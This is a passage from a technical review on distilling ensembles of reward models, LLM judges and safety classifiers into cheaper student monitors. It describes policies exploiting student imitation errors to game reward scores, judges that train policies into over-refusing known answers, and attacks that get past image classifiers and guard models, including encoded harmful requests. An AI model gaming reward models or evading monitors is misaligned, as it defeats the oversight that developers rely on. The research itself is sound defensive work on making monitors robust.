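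| Benchmark | What it tests | Combined judges | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 93.9 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | Harder choices among several responses | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | Real human preferences | 75.7 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers that are clearly right or wrong | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 82.6 | 89.3 |
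| RM-Bench | Judging substance despite differences in style | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | Difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | 87.8 | 83.4 |
| Average | | 86.0 | 88.6 |

A single reward model can score higher on average than the group that labelled its data. But smoothing may not be the reason, because the reward models also benefited from human judgement. Annotators fully verified up to half a million pairs, and the language models were given similar human-labelled examples when they judged new pairs. In a test on an earlier version of the data, reward models trained on data from the same process without human guidance levelled off at an average score of about 74, compared with 83 for the full process.

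The winning reward model was also an experimental version, trained on extra pairs whose original labels the researchers had reversed. The main 8-billion-parameter version, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.7, slightly below the judges. A reward model trained on the same data as the main version but built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3, so the choice of student mattered more than the difference between the main and experimental versions.

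The combined judges led on the two benchmarks that depend most on correct answers. They can work through a problem before giving a verdict, whereas the reward model gives its score directly. If that explains their lead, a policy trained against the reward model could raise its score by writing convincing but wrong solutions that the judges would have caught.

Liu and his colleagues tested their reward models with best-of-n selection on five sets of questions with checkable answers. Results kept improving as n grew for every model on every set, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They also trained a Llama 3.1 policy against the main 8-billion-parameter version. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9, compared with 34.4 after training against an older reward model with 27 billion parameters. They didn't optimise a policy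 against the combined judges, so neither test shows what share of the judges' robustness the reward models retained.

### Students that exaggerate a teacher's preferences

A student can also have a stronger bias than its teacher, which makes the covariance positive. In *RM-Distiller*, for example, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to imitate either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B. In the simplest version, the teacher chose the better response in each pair, and the student learned those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

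The researchers then tested the students on RM-Bench, where the response with the more elaborate style is the better one in easy pairs and the worse one in hard pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 48.2 |
| Student trained on GPT-4o's choices | 91.9 | 13.6 |
| Student trained with RM-Distiller | 86.4 | 32.2 |
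| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 52.1 |
| Student trained on Qwen3-14B's choices | 89.8 | 19.8 |
| Student trained with RM-Distiller | 87.2 | 34.6 |

Style sometimes misled GPT-4o. The simplest student distilled from it chose the more elaborate response almost every time, whether or not it was better. During optimisation, this student would reward a policy strongly for adding formatting and detail, and much less for being right.

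The transfer set probably contributed to the problem. Its responses came from four different language models, so style and quality could vary together, and the student could predict many of the teacher's choices from style alone. The same 3-billion-parameter model got 43.2% of the hard pairs right when trained on the original dataset's response pairs and labels.

RM-Distiller changes the simple method in three ways:

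- The teacher edits the worse response as little as possible to improve it, so the two responses in a pair differ mainly in quality.
- The student learns how large a difference the teacher sees, by minimising ((student's score for A − student's score for B) − (teacher's score for A − teacher's score for B))².
- The student also practises writing the teacher's responses, so that it keeps its general command of language.

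Together, these changes raised the GPT-4o student's RM-Bench average from 55.9 to 61.1. On EvalBiasBench, which tests for known biases in judging, its score rose from 30.0 to 57.5, and the Qwen3-14B student's rose from 47.5 to 63.8. On IFBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a response followed instructions, the new students outperformed their teachers. The GPT-4o student scored 57.9 to its teacher's 50.8, and the Qwen3-14B student scored 57.7 to its teacher's 54.2. Much of the exaggeration in the simple method was therefore avoidable, though the students still trailed their teachers by at least about 16 points on the hard pairs.

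Zhou and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 policy against the GPT-4o students, using three reinforcement-learning algorithms and two collections of prompts. The RM-Distiller student produced better policies than the simplest student in all six combinations. But GPT-4o judged the policies as well as teaching the students, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes would have scored well. Policies trained against either kind of student wrote responses about twice as long as before.

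These experiments show that a student can agree with its teacher on most pairs and still turn the teacher's weak preference for style into a strong one. They can't show how much of an ensemble's advantage a student keeps, because each student had only one teacher.

### How small differences between monitors affect a policy

Yue and Vance found that a few verdicts can change how a policy treats a whole category of questions. One strict judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The policy had correctly answered 12 of the 750 training questions that were about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals that it had previously known and that had not appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked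 the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had declined to name.

A majority vote of five judges gave little protection, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two policies trained on it refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals of former states that they had answered correctly before training.

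To test the effect of those 12 answers directly, Yue and Vance built two graders, one that accepted all 12 and one that rejected them all. The graders gave identical verdicts on everything else, and both were much more lenient than the strict judge. The policy trained on the grader that accepted the answers refused 5% of the former-state capitals, while the policy trained on the other refused 90%.

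This comparison resembles the case of a student that differs slightly from its ensemble. Policies trained against two monitors can behave very differently if the monitors' disagreements all concern one kind of question, even if they disagree on only 12 questions out of 750. Most developers would consider a monitor with that level of agreement (98.4%) an excellent copy. The overall rate of "I don't know" answers was only 6–8% with either grader, so it did not reveal the difference in behaviour.

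The policies also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected correct answers. One judge rejected 84% of a policy's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained on it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. If a student exaggerates its ensemble's preference and a policy then exaggerates the student's, the effects could compound, though neither Yue and Vance nor Zhou and colleagues tested that combination.

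The form of an answer spread just as easily. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions. Mistakes about single answers mostly stayed with the questions on which the policy had learned them. This distinction matters little for best-of-n selection, which can pick an answer because of one large imitation error, whether or not that error is part of a pattern. For reinforcement learning, however, imitation errors that cluster on one topic or style appear more dangerous than scattered errors of the same average size.

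The tasks were short factual questions, and a fairly strong KL penalty kept the policies close to where they had started. Yue and Vance ran one experiment on refusing requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the question remains open for longer responses.

### Distilling several reward models into the policy

A developer can avoid searching against a student by distilling the reward models straight into the policy. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* develops this approach, using the fact that a policy's probabilities imply a reward:

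implied reward = λ × log(new probability / original probability)

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has an implied reward equal to the real one, apart from a constant for each prompt. The developer therefore takes stored pairs of responses, scores them with a reward model, and trains the policy until the difference in implied reward within each pair matches the difference in score. The policy doesn't generate new responses during this training, so it can't search for weak points in the reward model the way best-of-n selection does.

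The researchers prove that a policy with the lowest possible loss is also optimal for the original reward model if the stored pairs cover every response the policy could write, which no real dataset does.

The method also extends to a set of reward models. The goal is to maximise the policy's improvement over its starting point, as measured by whichever reward model scores that improvement lowest. Each training batch compares the policy with the reward model it already matches best, and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. In theory, each reward model has an optimal policy, and training finds whichever of these is closest to the starting policy. The policy therefore ends up following one member of the set rather than an average of them.

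To test it, the researchers used a summarisation task with a controlled bias towards length. A separate reward model provided the correct preferences. They chose training sets in which the longer summary was preferred in 20% to 80% of pairs, and trained five reward models on subsets with different proportions, so that some favoured long summaries more than others. They report that, on biased data, distillation, particularly the pessimistic kind, performed much better than two standard methods that train directly on preferences, and about as well on unbiased data.

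This does distil a family of reward models, and it suggests that having several can help when the preference data are skewed. But it doesn't produce a low-compute monitor that the developer could use to select responses, train another policy or watch a system in use.

### Relabelling the policy's new responses

If imitation error grows because the policy moves away from the transfer set, the developer can update the transfer set during training. After a limited amount of policy training, the developer pauses, samples new responses from the policy and scores them with the full ensemble, which requires no new human labels. The student then trains on these scores and some of the older data before policy training resumes.

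Random samples show how large the imitation error usually is, but the responses that the student scores highest are more likely to reveal errors that the policy is exploiting. The sample should also include responses from earlier versions of the policy, because if the student wrongly gives a good kind of response a low score, reinforcement learning makes that kind rare, leaving few examples for the ensemble to correct.

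Relabelling uses up part of the compute saved by distillation. Suppose policy training requires 1 million scores, scoring one response with one model takes 1 unit of compute, and training the student on one response takes 3. The table compares the compute needed for an ensemble of five models and for a student the same size as one member. The student's total includes two training passes over the relabelled responses but excludes the first distillation.

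| Method | Cost in units | Saving over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble scores every response | 5,000,000 | None |
| Student scores every response, no relabelling | 1,000,000 | 5 times cheaper |
| Ensemble relabels 5% of responses | 1,550,000 | 3.2 times cheaper |
| Ensemble relabels 20% of responses | 3,200,000 | 1.6 times cheaper |

Even with frequent relabelling, the policy always trains against a student that learned from somewhat older responses. Shorter rounds reduce the delay but take more compute. Relabelling can correct only the imitation error, not the mistakes that the members share. In the example above, relabelling alone can at best lower the student's bound from 2.93 towards the ensemble's 2.68.

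Liu and colleagues' work on Skywork-Reward-V2 provides some evidence for repeated correction. In each of eight rounds, they found human-labelled pairs that their current reward model misjudged or was unsure about. For each pair, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from a large pool and had language models label them. They then retrained the reward model. Its average score rose from 71 to 79, and to 83 when they also reversed labels that appeared wrong. Without human guidance, it reached only about 74. The reward model also had more data in each round, so targeting its mistakes doesn't account for the whole gain. More importantly, the pairs came from existing public datasets, and no policy was optimised against the reward model between rounds to expose new mistakes.

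In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model mainly on the policy's own responses, collected only before reinforcement learning began. To label these responses right or wrong, they had a larger language model answer each question several times and treated its most common answer as correct if it appeared often enough. They used the policy's responses because a reward model trained only on the larger model's responses could face a considerable distribution shift when it scored the policy.

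During reinforcement learning, the large model's stored answers served as a second check. A response whose final answer differed from the stored one could not earn a positive reward, whatever the reward model's score. This check takes almost no compute and limits what the policy can gain from the reward model's errors, but it only works for questions with short answers that a program can compare.

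## Adversarial inputs in image classification

The size of an attack on an image classifier can be measured exactly. In the most common test, an attacker may raise or lower each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered picture looks almost the same to a person, so its correct label stays the same, and the attack succeeds if the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong. With a reworded prompt, someone would first have to judge whether the meaning had changed.

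Researchers also share a few standard attacks:

- The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) calculates how the classifier's loss depends on each colour value, then moves every value by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss.
- *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each one, brings any value that has moved too far back within the limit.
- *AutoAttack* combines several attacks, including some that use only the classifier's outputs, and counts a picture as safe only if all of them fail.

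*Robust accuracy* is the percentage of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Researchers can use it to compare a teacher, its student and a single-model baseline against the same attacks. Some of the experiments use several teachers.

### Distillation without attacks

Researchers once hoped that distillation itself would make networks robust. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed *defensive distillation*, in which a developer trains a network on labels and then distils it at a high temperature into a second network of the same design. The second network withstood an attack that changes a limited number of pixels.

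Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon broke the defence with stronger attacks. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, attribute its apparent success to *gradient masking*, in which the gradient that attacks follow becomes useless while the classifier's errors remain. Suppose a student trained at a temperature of 20 learns to give one class a lead of 3 points over another after its logits are divided by 20. The undivided lead is then 60 points. In use, the temperature returns to 1, so the leading class gets a probability of about 1 − e^(−60). A computer at ordinary precision rounds this to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 20 again.

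Goldblum and colleagues confirmed that distilling an ordinary teacher doesn't make a student robust. They then tried teachers that had been through *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked pictures correctly. The students in the table below were trained only on unaltered pictures. The figures are robust accuracy, in per cent, under 20 steps of PGD. MobileNetV2 is a small network designed for phones.

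| Dataset and teacher | Student | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10, robust WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 45.8 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100, robust WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 28.4 | 1.3 |

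The ordinary teacher classified 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, and its students did about as well. A developer who saw only those figures would not have known that all three networks failed on every attacked picture.

Students kept most of a robust teacher's robustness in two cases and almost none in two others. In one of the failures, the WideResNet teacher classified 84.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while its student reached 92.5%. A close copy would have kept the teacher's lower accuracy, so this student had probably learned the task much as an ordinary network does. On CIFAR-100, giving the original labels 5% of the weight in the loss raised the student's ordinary accuracy from 25.5% to 75.9%, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

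A student trained only to match its teacher's outputs on unaltered images may still react differently from the teacher when the pixels change. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) therefore also trains the student to match the teacher's input gradient, which measures how the teacher's output changes with each pixel. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained this way can be at least as robust as its teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation can transfer it efficiently.

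### Attacking the student during distillation

The method that Goldblum and colleagues propose, *adversarially robust distillation* (ARD), trains the student to give the teacher's answer even when the picture has been attacked. Its loss for one picture is

loss = a × T² × KL(student(x + δ), teacher(x)) + (1 − a) × (label loss on x)

where

- x is the original picture, and δ is the change within the allowed size that most increases the current student's label loss, which the developer finds with PGD
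- student(x + δ) is the student's set of probabilities for the attacked picture
- teacher(x) is the teacher's set of probabilities for the original, so the teacher never sees the attack
- KL is the KL divergence between those two sets of probabilities
- T is the temperature, used as in ordinary distillation
- a sets the weight of the teacher's part. Goldblum and colleagues usually set it to 1, which removes the labels from the loss, and used lower values for harder tasks.

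Ordinary adversarial training has the same structure but uses the correct label in place of teacher(x). The developer has to find a new δ whenever the student changes, because an attack on an earlier version may no longer work. This makes training much slower but doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished student.

With the robust ResNet-18 as its teacher, ARD raised the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 50.2%, above the teacher's 44.5%. A student can surpass its teacher here because it trains against attacks on its own weaknesses. Goldblum and colleagues report that ARD students also clearly outperformed networks of the same design trained adversarially without a teacher, so the teacher also contributed. ARD also worked with the WideResNet teachers whose robustness had mostly failed to transfer when students were distilled on unaltered images.

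### One teacher or four

*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) reports the closest test of an ensemble. The teacher was either one network or an ensemble of four that differed only in their random starting weights. The student had the same design as each teacher network, so running the ensemble would take four times as much compute as running the student.

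Their loss differs from ARD's in what the teachers see:

loss = cross-entropy between student(x′) and [α × (mean of the teachers' probabilities for x′) + (1 − α) × label]

Here x′ is the attacked image, and α is the weight of the teachers' predictions in the training target. The teachers also receive x′, so their predictions are useful only if the teachers are robust to the attack. When α is below 1, the target also includes the original label, which can correct some of the teachers' mistakes.

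The next table gives the students' robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. "Fast" adversarial training uses a weaker, one-step attack.

| Teachers' training | CIFAR-10, one teacher | CIFAR-10, four teachers | CIFAR-100, one teacher | CIFAR-100, four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.63 | 43.36 | 19.56 | 20.85 |
| Fast adversarial | 47.05 | 47.51 | 23.44 | 24.64 |
| Full adversarial | 47.66 | 47.96 | 24.61 | 24.93 |

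A network trained against the same attacks without a teacher reached 46.99% on CIFAR-10 and 19.67% on CIFAR-100. With full adversarial training, adding one teacher raised these results by 0.67 and 4.94 points. Using four teachers raised them by 0.97 and 5.26 points, about 0.3 points more than one teacher in each case. Repeated CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, with four runs of each kind, so the effect of the extra teachers is probably real but very small.

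When Maroto and colleagues set α to 0.5 in both cases, the CIFAR-10 student's robust accuracy rose from 44.63% with one ordinary teacher to 45.64% with four. Four teachers appear to make the student less robust than one when the two results being compared use different values of α. Even at the same α, both students were less robust than the network without a teacher, which reached 46.99%, so an ensemble of ordinary networks was a poor source of robustness either way.

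It is also unclear whether the adversarially trained ensemble had any extra robustness to pass on. Maroto and colleagues attacked a single network and an ensemble of four directly:

| Model | Robust accuracy under 7-step PGD | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 53.56 | 46.99 |
| Ensemble of four | 52.74 | 51.58 |

Under PGD, the ensemble was slightly less robust than a single network. Under AutoAttack it was 4.59 points better, but Maroto and colleagues didn't trust that result because the parts of AutoAttack that use only a model's outputs had no effect on the ensemble. They called for attacks designed for ensembles. If the AutoAttack figure is right, the student's retained share is 0.97/4.59, or 0.21. If the ensemble is no more robust than its members, it had no advantage for the student to retain, and the retained share is meaningless.

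An ensemble might have no such advantage because the attacker can follow the gradient of the average output to search for a change that misleads all four networks at once. Networks that differ only in their starting weights probably share many of the weak points this search finds, just as reward models from one pretraining run tend to overrate the same responses.

Even so, using several teachers that take less compute to train can be worthwhile. Fast adversarial training takes about a quarter as much compute as the full version, so four fast teachers take about as much as one full teacher. On CIFAR-100, the student of four fast teachers was about as robust as the student of one full teacher (24.64% against 24.61%) and classified more unaltered pictures correctly (58.8% against 56.9%). On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 0.15 points lower and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 1.35 points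 higher.

Maroto and colleagues' method still requires the developer to attack the student throughout training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by training the student only on unaltered pictures, with four adversarially trained teachers. The method adjusts each teacher's weight during training so that one teacher's poor predictions affect the student less. Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that such a student's robustness could depend heavily on the choice of teachers.

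### Teachers of different designs

If similar teachers share their weak points, adding teachers with different designs might help more than adding similar ones. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (Deng, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) combines a WideResNet with a vision transformer. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. Attacks on one type of network often fail on the other.

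The DARHT method gives the student a separate set of outputs for each teacher, much like the heads in Hydra. For each picture, it gives more weight to the teachers that classify that picture more accurately. The student was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and all the teachers in the table below were adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

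| Teachers | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two WideResNets | 63.6 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| Two vision transformers | 63.8 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| One of each | 65.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 |
| Two of each | 67.1 | 25.9 | 24.3 |

With two teachers, mixing designs improved robust accuracy under Auto-PGD by about 2 to 3 points, several times the gain Maroto and colleagues got from three extra teachers of one design. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Mixing training methods mattered less. On CIFAR-10, two teachers trained with different kinds of adversarial training produced a student with 50.6% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.9% when both teachers used the same kind.

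Several details make the results hard to apply to a monitor meant to use little compute. The student randomly switches off some of its internal features and averages several passes, which adds to the compute it needs. Randomness can also make gradient attacks less effective without making the network safer. All four students in the table used it, so it can't easily explain the differences between them, but it may have made all their figures too high. Deng and colleagues didn't report the robust accuracy of the teachers' combined output, so readers can't calculate how much of it the student kept.

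Deng and colleagues also tested an earlier method, RSLAD, which was more robust than DARHT. RSLAD uses one robust teacher. It trains the student, on both unaltered pictures and versions altered to fool the student, to match the teacher's answers for the unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, RSLAD's student had a robust accuracy of 30.5% under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.7% for DARHT's. DARHT's student was more accurate on unaltered pictures, by 67.0% to 57.9%, which gave it the higher average of the two figures. Deng and colleagues used that average as their main measure, but it could be misleading for a monitor under attack.

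### Why stronger teachers can produce weaker students

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that the most robust teacher available, which a developer would naturally pick, can be a very poor choice. They used RSLAD to distil publicly available robust networks into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table below shows four of these networks, labelled A to D in order of robustness. All figures are in per cent.

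| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Training pictures on which attacks transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.7 | 44.1 | 20 |
| B | 64.2 | 50.9 | 68 |
| C | 63.4 | 41.1 | 15 |
| D | 56.9 | 52.2 | 98 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The students of A and C did worse than a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, which reached 46.5% using TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern, because C is smaller than A and B but had the worst student.

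The last column measures whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Lee and Chung run the teacher on the original picture, on the picture altered to attack the student, and on the picture altered to attack the teacher. The attack on the student *transfers* if the teacher's output for the student's attacked picture is at least as close to its output for the teacher's attacked picture as to its output for the original.

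When an attack doesn't transfer to the teacher, the teacher stays nearly certain of the correct label. Its output then carries little more information than the label, and the student loses the main benefit of distillation. Students of such teachers kept improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. To test the effect of certainty separately, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into teacher B's outputs. Students became less stable under attack as the outputs became more certain.

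This seems to conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues, which may be because they used a different measure. They counted attacks that made the teacher give a wrong answer, whereas Lee and Chung counted those that shifted its probabilities, even if the answer stayed right. Deng and colleagues found that 40% of successful attacks on the student also misled its teachers when the teachers had different designs, compared with 46% to 50% when they had the same design, and saw the lower rate as an advantage. A teacher that still gives the right answer under attack, but with less certainty, could do well on both measures.

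Lee and Chung's remedy is to weight each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version of that image, so images on which the teacher stays certain get very little weight. This raised the robust accuracy of teacher A's student to 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method they tried. With the same remedy, the student of a wider version of teacher D reached 52.7%, so the choice of teacher still mattered.

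Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer an explanation for why certain teachers harm their students. They trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods and ten random seeds. All 60 networks of a design misclassified some of the 50,000 training pictures under attack, even at the point in training when each network was most robust. There were 8,979 such pictures for the small MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for the largest design. So a large teacher can handle thousands of pictures that a small student apparently cannot learn to classify robustly.

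With two classes, the pressure that one picture puts on the student during training is

teacher's probability for the correct class − student's probability for it

Suppose the student can't use the feature that identifies a picture, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, there is no gap to close, so training on the picture doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives 0.99, training pushes the student to close a gap of 0.49 every time the picture comes up. The student can do this only by memorising accidental details of that picture, which an attacker can then use to change the student's answers on other pictures.

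Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network that can't access one of the useful features. If the teacher is uncertain about the pictures the student can't learn, the student's error under attack approaches zero on the pictures it can learn, but if the teacher is confident about the unlearnable pictures, that error stays at about one half or higher, no better than guessing.

Real networks behaved similarly. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy averaged 40.7% for students of a very certain teacher and 50.6% for students of a less certain one. The first group had fallen 7.2 points from its peak during training, and the second 0.5 points. The proof applies only to the simplified network, and the two teachers differed in more than their certainty. But among the many public teachers that Lee and Chung tested, certainty on the hard pictures predicted the students' robustness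 well, while more robust teachers tended to have less robust students.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions could avoid some of this harm, because when members disagree about an image, the average has lower confidence than most of the individual predictions. But averaging won't help if five large members all assign high confidence to an answer that a small student can't compute.

### A bound on the student's robustness

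Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, prove a result that separates the ensemble's contribution from the student's. The *margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The result is

student's margin on the attacked picture ≥ M − 2Δ − 2Lε

where

- M is the ensemble's margin on the original picture, calculated from the average of the members' logits
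- Δ is the imitation error, here the largest gap between the student's and the ensemble's logits for any class on the original picture
- L is the student's *Lipschitz constant*, the most that any of its logits can change per unit of change in the picture
- ε is the length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

In the proof, imitation error can lower the correct class's logit and raise a rival's by up to Δ each, which reduces the margin by at most 2Δ. The attack can then lower the correct class's logit and raise the rival's by up to Lε each, which reduces the margin by at most another 2Lε. Li and colleagues state the bound with the average of the teachers' separate margins in place of M. M is never smaller than that average, so the version above is at least as strong, and their proof establishes it as an intermediate step.

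For example, suppose two teachers give logits of (5, 3, 0) and (5, 0, 3) to three classes, and the first class is correct. Each has a margin of 2. Their average is (5, 1.5, 1.5), which has a margin of 3.5, because the teachers disagree about which wrong answer is the closest rival. If the student's imitation error is 0.5 and its Lipschitz constant is 2, its margin under an attack of length 0.5 is at least 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 0.5, so its answer stays correct. The bound guarantees this for any attack shorter than 0.625:

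| Student | Imitation error | Lipschitz constant | Guaranteed against attacks shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect copy | 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 |
| Perfect copy of the logits | 0 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Imperfect copy, twice as sensitive | 0.5 | 4 | 0.313 |
| Perfect copy, twice as sensitive | 0 | 4 | 0.438 |

The sensitive student has a weaker guarantee than the less sensitive one, even though only the sensitive student matches the ensemble exactly on the original picture. The last term of the bound depends only on the student and the size of the attack, so a more robust ensemble can't reduce it directly, and better imitation on unaltered pictures won't necessarily reduce it. This is consistent with the failures Goldblum and colleagues reported, in which robust teachers produced students that weren't robust.

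Three conditions limit the bound's practical value. It assumes that the ensemble averages logits, while Maroto and colleagues averaged probabilities. The Lipschitz constant must hold for every picture the attack could reach, and for a deep network the smallest provable value is often too large to guarantee anything. The bound also assumes a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, whereas the standard attack limits the change to each colour value. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR picture by 8/255 each gives a length of 1.74, so the imperfect student's Lipschitz constant would have to be below 0.72 to guarantee its answer against that attack.

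The experiments in *MMT-ARD* use one ordinary and one robust teacher, so they don't test an ensemble of similar members. *MMT-ARD* reports a gain of 4.32 points in robust accuracy for the main student in its abstract, but in the detailed results that accuracy rises only from 49.00% to 49.34% under the weakest attack and falls from 13.76% to 12.92% under the strongest.

### Weaknesses that pass to the student

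Distillation can also pass on a teacher's particular weaknesses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs to mislead a ResNet-50 teacher and succeeded with about 85% of them. They then showed the successful images to ResNet-18 networks that had never seen an attack. The network trained on labels alone changed its answer on 44.2% of these images, while those distilled from the teacher changed theirs on 48% to 52%, depending on the distillation method.

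Ojha and colleagues ran a control with a different pair of networks to check whether distillation had made the students easier to attack in general. Photographs altered to mislead an unrelated network fooled the distilled and undistilled students about equally often. So the distilled students had picked up weaknesses specific to their teacher, even though they had learned only from its outputs or internal features on unaltered photographs.

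The effect disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network. However, using a student of a different design has a drawback, because useful properties also transferred less well between the two designs. A convolutional teacher trained to ignore changes in colour gave the same answer before and after such a change on 92.5% of photographs. Its convolutional student, trained without altered colours, did so on 82.1%, compared with 71.3% for a student without a teacher. A transformer teacher produced a smaller improvement.

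Using several teachers may reduce such weaknesses. In DARHT's mixed pair, the student correctly classified 27% of the images that its transformer teacher got wrong. The highest comparable figure for pairs in which both models had the same design was 8%.

In a small experiment, distilled text models also inherited a fault from their teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a network on Shakespeare's plays to write "tha" instead of "the", then distilled it. The students wrote "tha" more often than the control models did, and the fault grew stronger as training gave more weight to the teacher's outputs. The researchers planted this fault deliberately in a single teacher that predicts one character at a time, so the result is weak evidence of how often real monitors pass on their weaknesses.

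### From images to text

Text attacks have no natural equivalent of the limit of 8 in 255. An attacker can rewrite an entire prompt, translate it or put it in code, and the bound's 2Lε term is of little use when the change can be that large. The imitation part of the bound still works for reward models, but in a different form. The student ranks response A above response B whenever

ensemble's lead for A > (student's imitation error on B) − (student's imitation error on A)

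For this to protect against an attack, the imitation error has to be small on the attacked text itself.

The difference also affects how a developer could train the student. ARD reuses the teacher's output for the original picture, because a tiny change to the pixels can't turn a cat into a dog. Changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, so the ensemble would usually have to score each altered text again, as the teachers did in Maroto and colleagues' method. An ensemble of five would need five extra model runs for each one. Finding the alterations also takes longer, because an attacker can't change words in tiny steps along a gradient.

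Overly certain teachers would probably cause problems for distilled monitors too. Suppose five large safety classifiers can all read a harmful request written in a simple cipher, but the student is too small to decode it. Training the student to call that text harmful with 99% certainty could teach it to memorise the example, or to block everything that looks encoded. A developer could look for training examples that the student never learns to score correctly under attack, and give them less weight. But if the student then learns nothing from these examples, the ensemble would still have to handle inputs like them.

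The idea that several robust teachers help with text is still mostly an assumption. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods for making language models less sensitive to changes in their input, recommends an ensemble of robust teachers over a single one, but cites only one earlier paper. Maroto and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit would be small if the teachers differed only in their random seeds. Deng and colleagues found a larger benefit from mixing two very different designs. However, most current language models are transformers trained on similar text, and Kohli found that judges from different companies made many of the same mistakes.

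## Distilled safety classifiers for language models

A developer can train a small safety classifier for text on the verdicts of a large one, often called a *guard model*. The best-documented examples use a single teacher, so they show how closely a small model can copy a large one, but not whether a student keeps the extra protection of several teachers together. Most of the attacks in these studies are also collections of prompts written before the student existed.

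### From a large classifier to a small one

The transfer set consists of prompts, with or without responses. The student can learn the teacher's probability of harm for each example, called a *soft label*, or only the teacher's verdict, called a *hard label*.

Hard labels require a threshold. If it is 0.5, teacher scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "harmful". If five teachers decide by majority, 3–2 and 5–0 votes also produce the same label.

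The finished student needs its own blocking threshold. An operator can change this threshold without retraining, but choosing it well requires both harmful and harmless examples. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, left the threshold at 0.5 because their development data contained no harmless prompts. Without harmless prompts, lowering the threshold always looks like an improvement, because it catches more harm and the extra false alarms aren't measured.

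Some newer student models learn more than the teacher's verdict. The student in *OmniGuard* (2025), which handles several kinds of media, learns to give that verdict, name the type of harm and write out the teacher's explanation, with a separate loss for each.

### HarmAug

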